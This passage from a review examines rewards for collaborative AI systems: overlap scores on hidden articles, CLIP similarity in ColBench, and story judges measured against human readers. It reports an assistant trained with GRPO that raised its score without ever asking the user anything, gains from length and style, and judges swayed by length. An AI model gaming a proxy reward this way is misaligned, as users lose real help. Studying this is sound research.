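| Plain GRPO | 17.92 ± 0.29 | 1.00 | 353 |
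| Full method | 19.08 ± 0.51 | 4.89 | 960 |
| Full method, no effort penalty | 19.18 ± 0.40 | 6.00 | 1,396 |
| No prediction training | 18.03 ± 0.44 | 5.69 | 1,198 |
| Neither | 18.07 ± 0.35 | 5.79 | 1,168 |

The full method beats the untrained assistant by 5.39 points. An assistant trained with plain GRPO gets 4.23 of those points, or 78%, but in every test conversation it wrote one draft and stopped, so the simulated user never answered a question or commented on a draft. Even on a task designed to require collaboration, then, an assistant can get much closer to the hidden article without collaborating.

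This happened even though the prompt required the assistant to ask questions before writing the final document, an instruction the untrained model already didn't follow. GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in its sampled attempts. If all four attempts at a request begin with a finished document, comparing them can't reveal that asking a question would have scored higher. The effort penalty probably isn't the main cause, because the untrained model had the same habit before any penalty applied, but it may have helped keep the habit in place. By the published formula, a typical conversation under the full method loses about 0.6 points more to the penalty than a single draft does, roughly half of what it gains in overlap.

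Length could account for around three of the 4.23 points that plain GRPO gained. Its drafts are 36% longer than the untrained model's. If a token is about three-quarters of a word and the additional words match the article as often as the original ones did, the score would rise from 13.7 to about 16.9 for a 500-word article, or to between 16.3 and 17.3 for articles of 300 to 700 words. This estimate is rough and probably slightly high, because matches get harder to add as a draft grows.

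The assistant could also have learned what Medium articles are usually like. It went through 500 training articles 16 times, enough to pick up a common opening, a first-person voice or a typical way of ending. It could also have become better at guessing content from the request. A piece about sleeping after night shifts will probably mention caffeine, daylight and a phone on silent, whoever wrote it. Some of this is useful, since a person who wants a blog post may be glad of a draft that reads like one, but none of it depends on what this particular nurse did.

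Scoring each draft against a different Medium article of the same length could separate these explanations. If training raised that score almost as much as the score against the hidden article, the assistant would mostly have learned the length and style of the collection. Comparing drafts with another article on the same subject would then show how much of the improvement came from guessing typical content.

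The result is harder to dismiss given the scores of the assistants that did talk to the user. Those trained without prediction went through nearly six rounds and received about 80 words of replies, but scored only 0.11 to 0.15 points above plain GRPO, well within the margin of error. Adding prediction training raised their scores by 1.05 points with the effort penalty and 1.11 without it. These are the fairest comparisons in the paper because the assistants share a prompt and a procedure. Plain GRPO used a different, shorter prompt with no plan, no choice of actions and no hidden revision, so its 1.16-point deficit against the full method can't be attributed to prediction alone.

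Even the gains from prediction are only about one and a half to two standard errors, and each training method was run only once. Prediction training may well help with writing, since it raised the score in both comparisons and also in mathematics and programming. The reason it helps is less certain, because Zeng and colleagues measured how much hidden revision improved an answer only in mathematics, where the assistant can find its own mistake. In writing, a revision made before the user replies can't add a private fact the user hasn't mentioned yet.

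### Asking more questions

As a possible remedy, Zeng and colleagues tried to make the assistant ask more by adding a bonus that kept its choice among asking, drafting and committing more varied. In writing, questions rose from 32.7% to 46.1% of the full method's actions, but its score fell from 19.08 to 18.79. The assistant trained with neither prediction nor the effort penalty also asked more, and its score fell from 18.07 to 17.74. Both drops are within the margin of error. In mathematics, the full method's score fell much further, from 79.62 to 72.57, which is less surprising because the problem already contains everything the assistant needs.

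The bonus rewards variety rather than good questions, and the extra questions replaced drafts, which fell from 53.2% to 33.0% of the writing actions. So the experiment is good evidence against increasing the number of questions for its own sake, but it leaves open whether better questions would have helped. The nurse might say much more if the assistant asked what she had tried that failed than if it asked about her preferred tone.

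### A reward that depends on the simulated user

Zeng and colleagues ran their experiments without human users, and they call a study with people the most important next step. Wang and colleagues used people only to label turns in finished conversations. Both assistants could have adapted to the habits of one language model playing the user. The risk is greater for an assistant trained to predict that model's replies, because a person may complain about a draft in different terms or not complain at all.

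A separate experiment on the hidden-article task suggests that whether training works can depend on the simulated user. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, with GRPO and a reward based only on the final document's BLEU score. With an ordinary prompted model as the user, BLEU fell from 32.2 to 26.1 and output grew from 2,470 tokens to 4,000. After they fine-tuned the simulated user on example conversations, the same procedure gave a BLEU of 34.6 with 2,270 tokens. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the difference in results between the two simulated users is far larger than the variation among runs.

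Wang, Yuan and colleagues blame prompted users that accept flawed work or give away the target too early. Only BLEU counts towards the score, so approval doesn't raise it directly, but a user who praises a bad draft gives the assistant no help in fixing it. They describe the fine-tuned user as matched to human behaviour. According to their implementation details, however, a larger Qwen model simulated the 16,028 writing conversations used to train it, so the better result still depends on one language model imitating another.

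## ColBench and web pages scored by likeness to a hidden design

The hidden target can also be a design, in which case the grader compares pictures instead of words. Researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley released the benchmark ColBench (Collaborative Agent Bench) in March 2025. In its design task, an assistant builds a web page for a simulated client who has a particular page in mind. The reward at the end of the task depends on how much the finished page looks like the one the client had in mind.

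### A client who compares two pages

ColBench's hidden pages come from WebSight, a collection of 2 million synthetic web pages with screenshots that *Unlocking the conversion of Web Screenshots into HTML Code* (2024) introduced. According to Si, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Design2Code*, one language model invented ideas for websites and a second wrote a short, simple page for each. They found that WebSight pages average 647 tokens and 19 HTML tags, while the 484 real web pages they collected for their own benchmark average about 31,000 tokens and 158 tags. The hidden pages in ColBench are about 100 lines of HTML each.

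One language model wrote each WebSight page from another model's idea, so no client ever asked for these pages. The nurse's article on night shifts, by contrast, came from someone with something to say, and closeness to it is some evidence of having understood her.

The simulated user is Qwen2-VL-72B, a model from Alibaba that reads images as well as text. It starts with a vague request, such as a website for a shop, preferably in green. When the assistant submits a page, a program renders it as it would appear in a browser. The simulated user compares this image with the hidden page and describes the differences, and the assistant revises its page. This continues for up to ten rounds.

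Suppose the hidden page is for a bakery, with a wide photograph of bread at the top and the opening hours in a green strip below it. If the assistant's first draft leaves out the photograph and puts the hours in a blue sidebar, the client might reply that the hours should run across the page, on green, under a large photo. That one message corrects three faults, whereas Zeng and colleagues' simulated writer named only the most important fault in a draft. Llama-3.1-8B, which ColBench's developers trained, can't read images, so it never sees its own page and depends on the client to learn how it looks.

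### What a CLIP score measures

The grader uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained it on pictures with captions, so that a picture and its own caption produce similar lists of numbers. Such a list is an embedding. If u is the embedding of the finished page and v that of the hidden page, the reward is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and researchers usually multiply it by 100. Unlike BLEU, it doesn't require the assistant to reproduce any particular piece of the target. Two pages that look the same get the same score even if their code differs, as a client would want.

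CLIP learned from captions, so its embeddings mostly reflect what captions tend to mention. A caption might mention a bakery website with a photo of bread, but it would rarely mention the gap between the heading and the first button. The embedding therefore captures a page's subject, main colours and rough layout, and is much less sensitive to details.

Low resolution adds to the problem. Si and colleagues used a common small version, ViT-B/32, which takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into 49 squares. A screenshot 1,280 pixels wide shrinks to less than a fifth of its width, so letters 16 pixels high end up under 3 pixels high, and a margin 10 pixels too wide is off by less than 2. Two bakery pages that differ only in whether they give the Sunday closing time as two o'clock or four would have almost identical embeddings.

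Si and colleagues painted over the words before computing the CLIP embedding, and measured text, position, colour and missing elements separately. They chose not to combine these measures into one score because they intended them for diagnosis. Training on ColBench requires a single number, which comes from CLIP alone.

A screenshot also can't show whether the page works. An order form that sends nothing gets full marks if it looks right. This hardly matters for WebSight's simple pages, but it would for a real shop. *WebUIProof* (2026) adds a separate reward component that measures how often a program succeeds in filling in the page's forms and clicking its links. The reward also includes small bonuses for interactive features, to discourage pages that look fine but do nothing.

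### How well CLIP agrees with people

The main evidence for using CLIP on web pages comes from Si and colleagues, who gave models a screenshot of a real page and asked for code that would reproduce it. For 100 of these pages, five annotators compared pairs of attempts and chose the one more similar to the original. Si and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression with five automatic measures on half of 588 clear wins and losses, and it predicted the other half with 76.9% accuracy. CLIP had the largest coefficient, 10.2, followed by the position of matching elements at 7.8. Text similarity had no clear relation to the annotators' choices.

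The coefficients make CLIP look more important than it probably is, because CLIP scores vary less than the other measures. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, led Google's Gemini Pro Vision by 3.0 points on CLIP and 8.2 points on position. When each lead is multiplied by its coefficient, the position lead shifts the prediction about twice as much as the CLIP lead (0.64 against 0.31 in log-odds). CLIP is informative about how similar two pages look to people, but it isn't a good substitute for the other four measures.

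One comparison also shows that CLIP and human annotators can both favor a model that invents text. WebSight VLM-8B, a model trained on WebSight pages, often added text that wasn't in the original. Its block-match score, which falls when elements are missing or made up, was 55.9, against 78.5 for a model that Si and colleagues trained. Yet annotators preferred the WebSight model to a baseline in 54% of cases, and preferred the other model to the same baseline in only 38%. The WebSight model's CLIP score was also slightly higher, at 86.5 against 85.8. Si and colleagues conclude that human preference shouldn't be the final measure of quality either, since people comparing pages look at the overall layout and skip the details. Those details matter to people who use the page. Invented opening hours on a bakery's site, for example, would send customers to a closed shop.

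Later work is less favourable to CLIP. In *Vision2Code*, Periasami, Wang and Dhingra (2026) asked four people to rate 180 attempts to reproduce images with code. Scores from the same small version of CLIP had a correlation of 0.44 with the average rating. DreamSim, a newer measure of visual similarity, reached 0.69, and image-reading judges given a rubric for each type of image reached about 0.84. The images were charts, diagrams and documents, where a wrong label or a reversed arrow is a serious error, so CLIP would probably do somewhat better on web pages. Still, 0.44 is low for a score meant to show an assistant which of two similar attempts is better.

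*UI2Code^N* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP similarity as a reward for training a model that turns a screenshot into a working page. Reinforcement learning with this reward made the fine-tuned model worse on two benchmarks. Training the same fine-tuned model on an image-reading judge's scores made it moderately better, and a reward based on ranking several attempts against each other worked best. This is the most direct evidence against ColBench's reward, but it has two weaknesses. Yang and colleagues also evaluate mostly with an image-reading judge, which favours models trained on one. And their model was already good at copying a design it could see, so most of its remaining errors were probably small. An assistant that knows only that the client wants a green shop page makes much bigger mistakes, and CLIP can detect many of them.

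### How SWEET-RL scores each turn

ColBench's developers built a training method for it called SWEET-RL. Like the methods in CollabLLM and Wang and colleagues' work, it credits each of the assistant's turns separately. To do so, it trains a second model, the critic, which receives the hidden page as part of its input. The assistant never receives the page, so after training it can work with real clients, when no hidden page exists.

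The critic learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, one of which ended with a higher similarity than the other. It gives each turn a score based on the words in it:

score of a turn = average over its tokens of log(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability the critic assigns to a token, given the conversation and the hidden page, and p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model that the critic started from. Training adjusts the critic so that the turn scores of the better conversation add up to more than those of the worse one:

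loss = −log σ(β × (sum for the better conversation − sum for the worse one))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss is small when the critic scores the better conversation much higher than the worse one. Training on many pairs can teach the critic which kinds of turn tend to appear in conversations that end well, even though nobody has labelled individual turns.

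Averaging over tokens prevents a long turn from scoring highly just by adding up many slightly favoured words, as it could with a plain sum. (Wang and colleagues' learned shares do use a sum.) The critic can still score long turns higher if the better conversations happen to contain more of them.

In the second stage, the assistant produces several candidate replies at the same point in a conversation, and the critic scores them. Suppose the bakery's client has just made the first request:

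| Candidate reply | Critic's score | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| A page with a large photo and a green strip | 0.11 | Preferred |
| A question about what visitors should see first | 0.06 | Preferred |
| A question about the shop's phone number | −0.03 | Rejected |
| A page with a blue sidebar | −0.08 | Rejected |

The scores are invented for illustration. The assistant then learns from these preferred and rejected replies by direct preference optimisation, as in CollabLLM.

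The best reply in this example is a lucky guess. The critic can check a green strip against the hidden page, but the assistant had no access to that page, and the same guess would be wrong for another client. Over many tasks, the effects of most such guesses should cancel out. The exceptions will be guesses that match features WebSight pages have in common, so the assistant may learn the typical style of those pages along with better ways of consulting a client.

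The loss also depends only on which conversation scored higher, not by how much. If two conversations score 0.781 and 0.779, the loss still trains the critic to rate the first higher, although CLIP similarity is far too rough to support that distinction. Leaving near-ties out of the training data would avoid the problem.

### Fifteen points from worst to best

The average similarities, multiplied by 100, are as follows.

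| Assistant | One attempt, no conversation | With conversation | With conversation, after SWEET-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1 | 72.4 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 68.6 | 78.1 | – |

Conversation raises both models' scores by more than 9 points. In the hidden-article task, by contrast, Zeng and colleagues' assistant made most of its gain without receiving a single reply. The likely reason for the difference is that the client here looks at both pages and tells the assistant how they differ. A few sentences can cover most of what matters in a 100-line page, but not the wording of a 700-word article.

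SWEET-RL adds another 5.3 points and brings the small model within 0.4 of GPT-4o. It is hard to tell how much better the pages are, because all five averages lie within 15 points of each other and nobody knows where the useful part of the scale begins, though it is certainly above zero. In Si and colleagues' tests, CogAgent failed almost completely at reproducing web pages, with a block-match score of 7.1 out of 100, yet its CLIP similarity was 75.5, compared with 87.2 for the best GPT-4V version. ColBench uses different pages, so its scores aren't directly comparable with these, but a score in the seventies clearly doesn't mean that a page is three-quarters right.

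Scores are also close together on other benchmarks. Yang and colleagues report CLIP scores of 81.6 for GPT-5 and 77.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a gap of less than 4 points, while the two models' scores for element position differ by almost 10. In *WebRenderBench* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model scores 70.0 on the simplest pages and one 24 times its size scores 74.8, only about 5 points more. By that standard, the 5.3-point gain from SWEET-RL could be substantial, comparable to using a much larger model. The remaining 0.4-point gap between the trained model and GPT-4o could easily be meaningless.

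Comparing each hidden page with another page picked at random from WebSight would give a baseline for interpreting the scores. If two unrelated pages typically score 60, Llama's first attempt at 63.1 is barely better than chance and the later gains are large. If they score 40, most of the improvement over an unrelated page came with the first attempt. Testing the trained model without any conversation would also show how much of its gain comes from knowing what WebSight pages usually look like.

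ColBench also reports a win rate, which is how often one assistant's page has a higher CLIP similarity to the hidden design than another's. SWEET-RL improves on other methods for training over several turns by 6 percentage points on this measure, but this isn't independent evidence because it relies on the same similarity scores. The win rate does show whether an improvement is spread over many tasks or comes from a few, which an average can hide. It can't reveal errors in CLIP, so if a wrong price list doesn't affect the similarity score, it doesn't affect the win rate either. It also counts a win by a thousandth of a point the same as a win by ten points. Human comparisons of the finished pages would have provided an independent check on CLIP.

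### A judge distracted by length and format

Instead of training a critic, one can ask an existing language model which turn is best. ColBench's developers tried this and observed that a fixed judge's choices depended too much on a reply's length and format and too little on its usefulness. That supports their decision to train a critic on how conversations ended.

The setting limits how far this observation generalizes. The judge was a model with 8 billion parameters, small even in 2025, and it was choosing between turns in ColBench's programming task, not looking at web pages or grading finished work. A turn in the middle of a conversation is harder to judge than a finished product because its value depends on what the other person says next. An untrained judge can judge by little except appearance, as in Wu and colleagues' example of a judge that preferred broken code to a useful question.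 Neither result shows that a larger judge would make the same mistake when comparing two finished bakery pages.

An advantage of CLIP similarity is that adding sections to a page raises its score only if they make the page look more like the target. A confident tone or a tidy explanation in the chat doesn't affect the score.

### Does the client have a design in mind?

ColBench assumes that the client knows exactly what the page should look like. Its developers acknowledge that real users may have only a general idea, but defend a clear reference as a reasonable assumption. It is reasonable for some work, such as when a company wants its old site rebuilt or a shop has a sketch from a designer, because the client has a definite target and mainly needs to communicate it. A fixed reference also makes results repeatable. Two assistants given the same client and hidden page can be compared fairly,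 which is much harder if the client's wishes change along the way.

The assumption is much weaker for a bakery owner who wants "something nice, maybe green". *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) distinguishes three problems that can look alike in a chat: the user may not have formed a preference yet, may have left some details open, or may have decided something and failed to communicate it. ColBench's client has only the third problem. Interviews for *DuetUI* (2025), a system that builds interfaces together with its user, suggest that the first is common. All 12 participants stated their goals in stages. They began with a basic motivation to get a first result, and working with that result changed what they wanted.

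In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a simulated user that has to discover what it wants. Its wishes form a tree, from vague ones at the top ("includes an animal") to specific ones further down ("a pet", then "a cat"). The user can state a wish only after discovering it, which happens when the assistant asks about that exact possibility or shows a draft that contains it. Near misses also help if there are enough of them. A general question such as "what type of pet?" doesn't help, because the user doesn't know the answer yet. The assistant's reward is the number of wishes discovered in each turn, minus a penalty for long replies.

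With these users, assistants that mainly ask clarifying questions do badly. When Kim and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B to help users find out what they wanted in a drawing task, its discovery score fell from 45.6% to 40.0%, because it asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. CollabLLM had the same problem. Given the same prompt, Qwen3-8B offered concrete options, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. In a study of 75 people doing writing tasks, participants were more satisfied with assistants trained this way than with the alternatives, and spent less time on the tasks.

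ColBench does better on this point than one might expect, because its client reacts to the pages it is shown. An assistant can therefore succeed by drafting early and revising, which also suits people who recognise what they want only when they see it. But ColBench probably overvalues direct questions. Its client can always look up the answer to "which colour should the header be?", while the bakery owner may not know, or may give an answer and regret it on seeing the page.

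Kim and colleagues also use a hidden target. They extract each tree of wishes from an existing story, article or drawing, so the end point is fixed even though the simulated user can't see all of it at first. They assume that a wish, once discovered, never changes. Their experiments are good evidence that a client's uncertainty affects which assistant does best, but they can't show what happens when a client ends up wanting something quite different from the original.

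Scoring by likeness also penalizes differences in details the client leaves open. The bakery owner may not care whether the footer is grey or white, but if the hidden page has a grey one, a white one lowers the score. This matters in practice because a design that differs from the target is often better. Si and colleagues showed annotators real web pages next to GPT-4V's attempts to copy them, without saying which was which, and asked which was better designed. They chose the copy in 64% of cases. Both versions had placeholders instead of photographs, which may have hurt the originals more. Even so, a likeness score would have penalized those copies for every difference from the original, including the ones that made people prefer them.

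## Story judges compared with human readers

Training an assistant on a judge's scores, with no hidden target, makes sense only if those scores tend to match people's preferences. Researchers have tested this mainly on short stories and other creative writing, and two benchmarks from 2025 appear to give very different results. The best judge on one picks the readers' favourite 73% of the time, while the average judge on the other does little better than chance.

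### Accuracy and kappa

In the usual test, a judge reads two texts written for the same request and picks the one it rates higher. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the text that people preferred. Guessing gives 50%, so an accuracy of 73% is a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Chance agreement isn't always 50%. If a reader and a judge compare 100 pairs of drafts, labelled A and B, and both tend to choose A, they would be expected to agree on more than 50 pairs by chance.

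| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader picks A | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Reader picks B | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 70 pairs. But two people with these habits would agree on about 54 pairs even if they never read the drafts, because 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

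A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here it is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.35. If the reader and the judge each choose A half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is twice the accuracy minus 1. An accuracy of 70% then gives a kappa of 0.40, and 54% gives 0.08.

### How disagreement among readers limits a judge

Suppose that in every pair 70% of readers prefer one draft and 30% prefer the other. A judge that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a randomly chosen reader 70% of the time. No judge can do better without knowing something about that particular reader. Two random readers agree with each other even less often, in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. More generally, if two readers agree with probability a, a judge's agreement with single readers can't exceed

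ceiling = ½ + ½ × √(2a − 1)

The true limit is lower still if some pairs divide readers more than others.

An experiment in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) happens to match this example. Experts compared ten pairs of research reports, with five experts for each pair. Two experts agreed 58% of the time, and a GPT-5.5 judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. Because the experts disagreed so often, even the best possible judge would reach only about 70%. The judge also matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs. With so few pairs, the judge's true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, so the experiment is more useful for showing how to read such a figure than for measuring how good the judge is.

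The ceiling depends on who the readers are. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) lists a kappa of 0.42 for readers with a Master of Fine Arts degree choosing the better of two excerpts, and 0.08 for lay readers. If readers chose the first and second excerpts equally often, the ceilings are about 82% and 64%. An accuracy of 64% could therefore be the best possible against individual lay readers but would leave plenty of room for improvement against trained writers. Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement, as the same list gives a kappa of only 0.27 for experts applying tests of story craft.

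Agreement among readers also depends on what they are asked to judge. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers of Korean essays agreed more on total scores than on creativity. All three scored every language model's essays above the students' on average, but they ranked the models differently.

A benchmark can largely avoid this limit by combining many readers' opinions into one label, because a judge could in principle predict the majority's choice every time. Accuracy then measures agreement with the majority, which can be far higher than agreement with any one reader.

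### Reddit votes as labels

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, took their labels from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post ideas for stories, others write them, and readers vote for the ones they like. Raw vote counts are a poor measure of quality because an early story has more time to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore paired stories written for the same idea under these rules:

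- Each story has at least 10 votes and 50 words, and at most 2,048 tokens.
- The vote counts differ by at least 25% of the winner's count.
- The winner is the later post, so it won despite having less time.

In the pairs that remained, the longer story won 65% of the time, so a judge could have scored 65% just by always picking it. To remove this shortcut, Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length and deleted pairs until the longer story won half the time. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from later.

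The filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs without the posting-time rule levelled off at 65% on the test. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs without length balancing, reached 70% and strongly preferred longer stories.

Fein and colleagues tested ten language models as judges, showing each pair in both orders. They also trained their own graders on the votes. Some of the results were:

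| Grader | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 71% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| Trained to reason in writing, then choose | 72% |
| Trained to output a score | 78% |

The best trained grader is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that gives each story a score. It is trained to score the winning story above the losing one, using a loss of the same form as that of SWEET-RL's critic. A second trained grader, which names its choice without explaining it, did about equally well. With 2,480 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the best grader's lead over Claude is real, even though it is a much smaller model.

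Some of that lead probably comes from learning what this forum likes. In three of their six prompts, Fein and colleagues asked the judges which story would get more Reddit votes rather than which was better. They used the prompt that worked best for each model family, so some prompted judges may also have been predicting votes.

### A much smaller lead on new stories

In a 2025 preprint, Fein and colleagues tested whether the trained grader works on new text. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 ideas, and the grader picked the best and worst story for each idea. Then 46 crowd workers compared the two, with 10 to 13 people reading each pair. They chose the story the grader had picked as best 56.4% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance on these stories.

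The drop from 78% to 56% is partly because the Reddit labels combine many votes, while the 56% measures agreement with individual readers. If crowd workers agree with each other as little as the lay readers in Spangher and colleagues' list, even a judge that always picked the majority's favorite would agree with individual readers only about 64% of the time. Stories by the same two models are probably also more alike than stories by different people, which would make it harder to choose between them.

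Still, telling the best of 64 stories from the worst should be one of the easier comparisons, so 56% is a weak result. The 56% also matters more for training than the 78%, because GRPO compares several drafts by the same model, and a grader is useful there only if it can tell such drafts apart. On five other writing benchmarks, made up largely of model-written text and edited drafts, the trained grader scored between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the fifth.

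### Pairs without obvious faults

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which researchers at ByteDance and the open research group M-A-P built to test taste rather than error detection. It has 1,200 pairs of answers in English and 600 in Chinese, covering 51 kinds of writing from cover letters and marketing emails to poems. Two creative-writing instructors planned the requests, and 20 language models answered each request five times. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request.

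Eleven trained annotators then marked answers from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 3 (creative and fit to publish). A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same answer, the two answers' marks differed by at least one point, and their lengths weren't too far apart. Three people choosing between two answers always produce a majority unless someone calls a tie, so the first condition is weak and most of the selection comes from the gap in marks.

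The answers are also only loosely matched for length. The preferred English answers average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long answers account for much of the difference, and the medians are closer, at 962 and 792.

| Grader | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four reward models that output a score | 47–63% | 51–56% |
| Fourteen prompted judges | 46–69% | 42–63% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 57% | 50% |
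| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 63% | 63% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 73% |

The reward models that output a score average 52.7% accuracy across English and Chinese, and the prompted judges average 53.9%. The three RM-R1 models, which are reward models that reason in writing before choosing, average 67% in English and 62% in Chinese. The paper's summary gives 81.8% as the accuracy of this type, but that figure is for one model in one language.

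Prompted judges also vary widely around their average. In English, Doubao-1.5-Pro, a ByteDance model, reached 68.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%, both well above chance with 1,200 pairs. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% in Chinese, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it often picks what the annotators disliked.

The 52.7% figure warrants caution. Two of the four models behind it, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have identical English results in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the other. Two different models are very unlikely to match that closely, so one row is probably a copying error. AceMath is also a reward model for mathematics, so its weakness on poetry and scripts is not surprising.

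The paper also emphasises that accuracy varies widely by genre. AceMath, for instance, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing, but those percentages match 2 of 11 pairs and 8 of 13, far too few to say much about either genre. The evidence of failure is stronger for English scripts, where 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50%, although there seem to be only 23 pairs. The annotators' guidelines for scripts mention stage directions, sets and sound effects, while the judges' instructions covered only creativity, style and emotional resonance, so the judges may have applied a different standard.

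### Why accuracy falls without easy cues

A judge can do well on ordinary preference data even if it is poor at comparing style and originality. Suppose 60% of the pairs contain a plain fault, such as a wrong fact or an ignored instruction, and the judge gets 95% of those right. The other 40% differ only in style and originality, and it gets 55% of those right. Its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 55% = 79%. On a benchmark that leaves out the pairs with faults, the same judge would score 55%.

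*Beyond Correctness* explains the low scores by suggesting that reward models have learned to detect mistakes rather than to recognise good writing. They reach about 95% on the objective tasks of RewardBench, a general test that includes unsafe answers and factual errors. This explanation is plausible, but people probably also disagree more on the pairs left over, which would lower the highest score any judge could reach.

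Easy cues don't fully explain the gap between the two benchmarks, because LitBench balanced length more strictly and its judges still scored higher. Differences between the texts are a likely reason. LitBench's stories were written by people, some of whom write much better than others. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they found the losing stories weren't generally ungrammatical, but many were dry or confusing, and some had too many characters. WritingPreferenceBench compares answers from recent language models, which rarely write such confusing stories. A judge may find a confusing story easier to recognise than a competent but predictable one.

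### Does written reasoning help?

Written reasoning lowered accuracy from 78% to 72% on LitBench, while the best grader on WritingPreferenceBench is one that reasons. These results conflict less than they seem to. Fein and colleagues trained graders on the same votes with and without written reasoning, which tests its effect fairly directly. *Beyond Correctness* compares finished models that differ in many other ways. Two of them, both 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 models that reason before choosing, are 25 points apart in English accuracy, so something other than the presence of reasoning must explain that gap. Among the prompted judges, too, reasoning ability had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.08).

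How a grader learns to reason probably matters more than whether it reasons. Fein and colleagues trained their reasoning grader to imitate explanations from GPT-4.1, which picks the readers' favourite only 70% of the time when used as a judge. The trained grader picked it 72% of the time.

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with 500 test pairs of stories labelled by professional screenwriters. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the screenwriters on 60.0% of the pairs and Claude 4 Sonnet on 62.0%. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate Gemini's reasoning reached 63.1%. In both studies, the trained model scored only 2 or 3 points higher than the model it imitated.

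Li, Lei and colleagues then continued training with GRPO, rewarding the grader when its final choice matched the label, regardless of its reasoning. This raised accuracy to 68.3%, clearly better than the 54.1% reached by a model of the same size that outputs only a score. The amount of data may explain why LitBench found the opposite. Fein and colleagues had 43,827 pairs labelled by votes, perhaps enough for a model to learn the forum's taste directly. Li, Lei and colleagues had just over 4,000 pairs labelled by screenwriters and filled in the rest with labels on which several language models agreed.

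Rewarding only the final choice between two options can reinforce poor reasons, because a grader can give a poor reason and still be right half the time. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for covering the points a human critic would raise, learned from 12,000 written critiques. With Gemma3-12B as the grader, this extra reward raised accuracy from 67.2% to 69.6% on LitBench and from 62.1% to 65.2% on another test of writing quality.

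Their results also suggest that RM-R1's success on WritingPreferenceBench doesn't carry over to other stories. RM-R1-14B scores 65.1% on LitBench, below the 69.8% of UltraRM-13B, an older model that outputs a score directly. The comparison is indirect because the 81.8% on WritingPreferenceBench came from the 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1.

### Newer judges

Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested several on 263 pairs of texts from WritingPreferenceBench. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They also counted how often a judge contradicted itself by choosing the same position, and so a different text, after the swap.

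Such a judge is right in exactly one of the two orders, so these pairs contribute an accuracy of 50%. If f is the share of contradictory pairs, the accuracy on the others is approximately

consistent accuracy = (overall accuracy − f / 2) / (1 − f)

The last column below uses this formula.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Contradictory pairs | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 46% | 55% |
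| Kimi-K2.6 | 56% | 11% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 62% | 72% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 18% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 62% | 16% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 64% | 21% | 68% |

The margin of error on overall accuracy is about 6 points, so GPT-5.2's result is compatible with guessing, but Qwen3-32B's isn't. General ability is evidently a poor guide to how well a model judges stories. DeepSeek-V4-Flash looks mediocre overall, but it agreed with the annotators on 72% of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same after the swap. Asking this judge twice and discarding contradictory verdicts would give a cleaner training signal, but it would lose more than half the pairs.

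Giving the judges a rubric hardly helped. GPT-5.2 improved from 53% to 57%, and the other models stayed the same or did slightly worse. This counts somewhat against the idea that judges fail mainly because they don't know the annotators' criteria.

The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may make some of these problems worse. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah, 2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through that training and found that they became more swayed by display order and story length. When asked which text was "more creative", the trained judges no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in scrambled order. They did reliably prefer the story when asked which was better, so the wording of a judge's prompt can greatly affect its choices.

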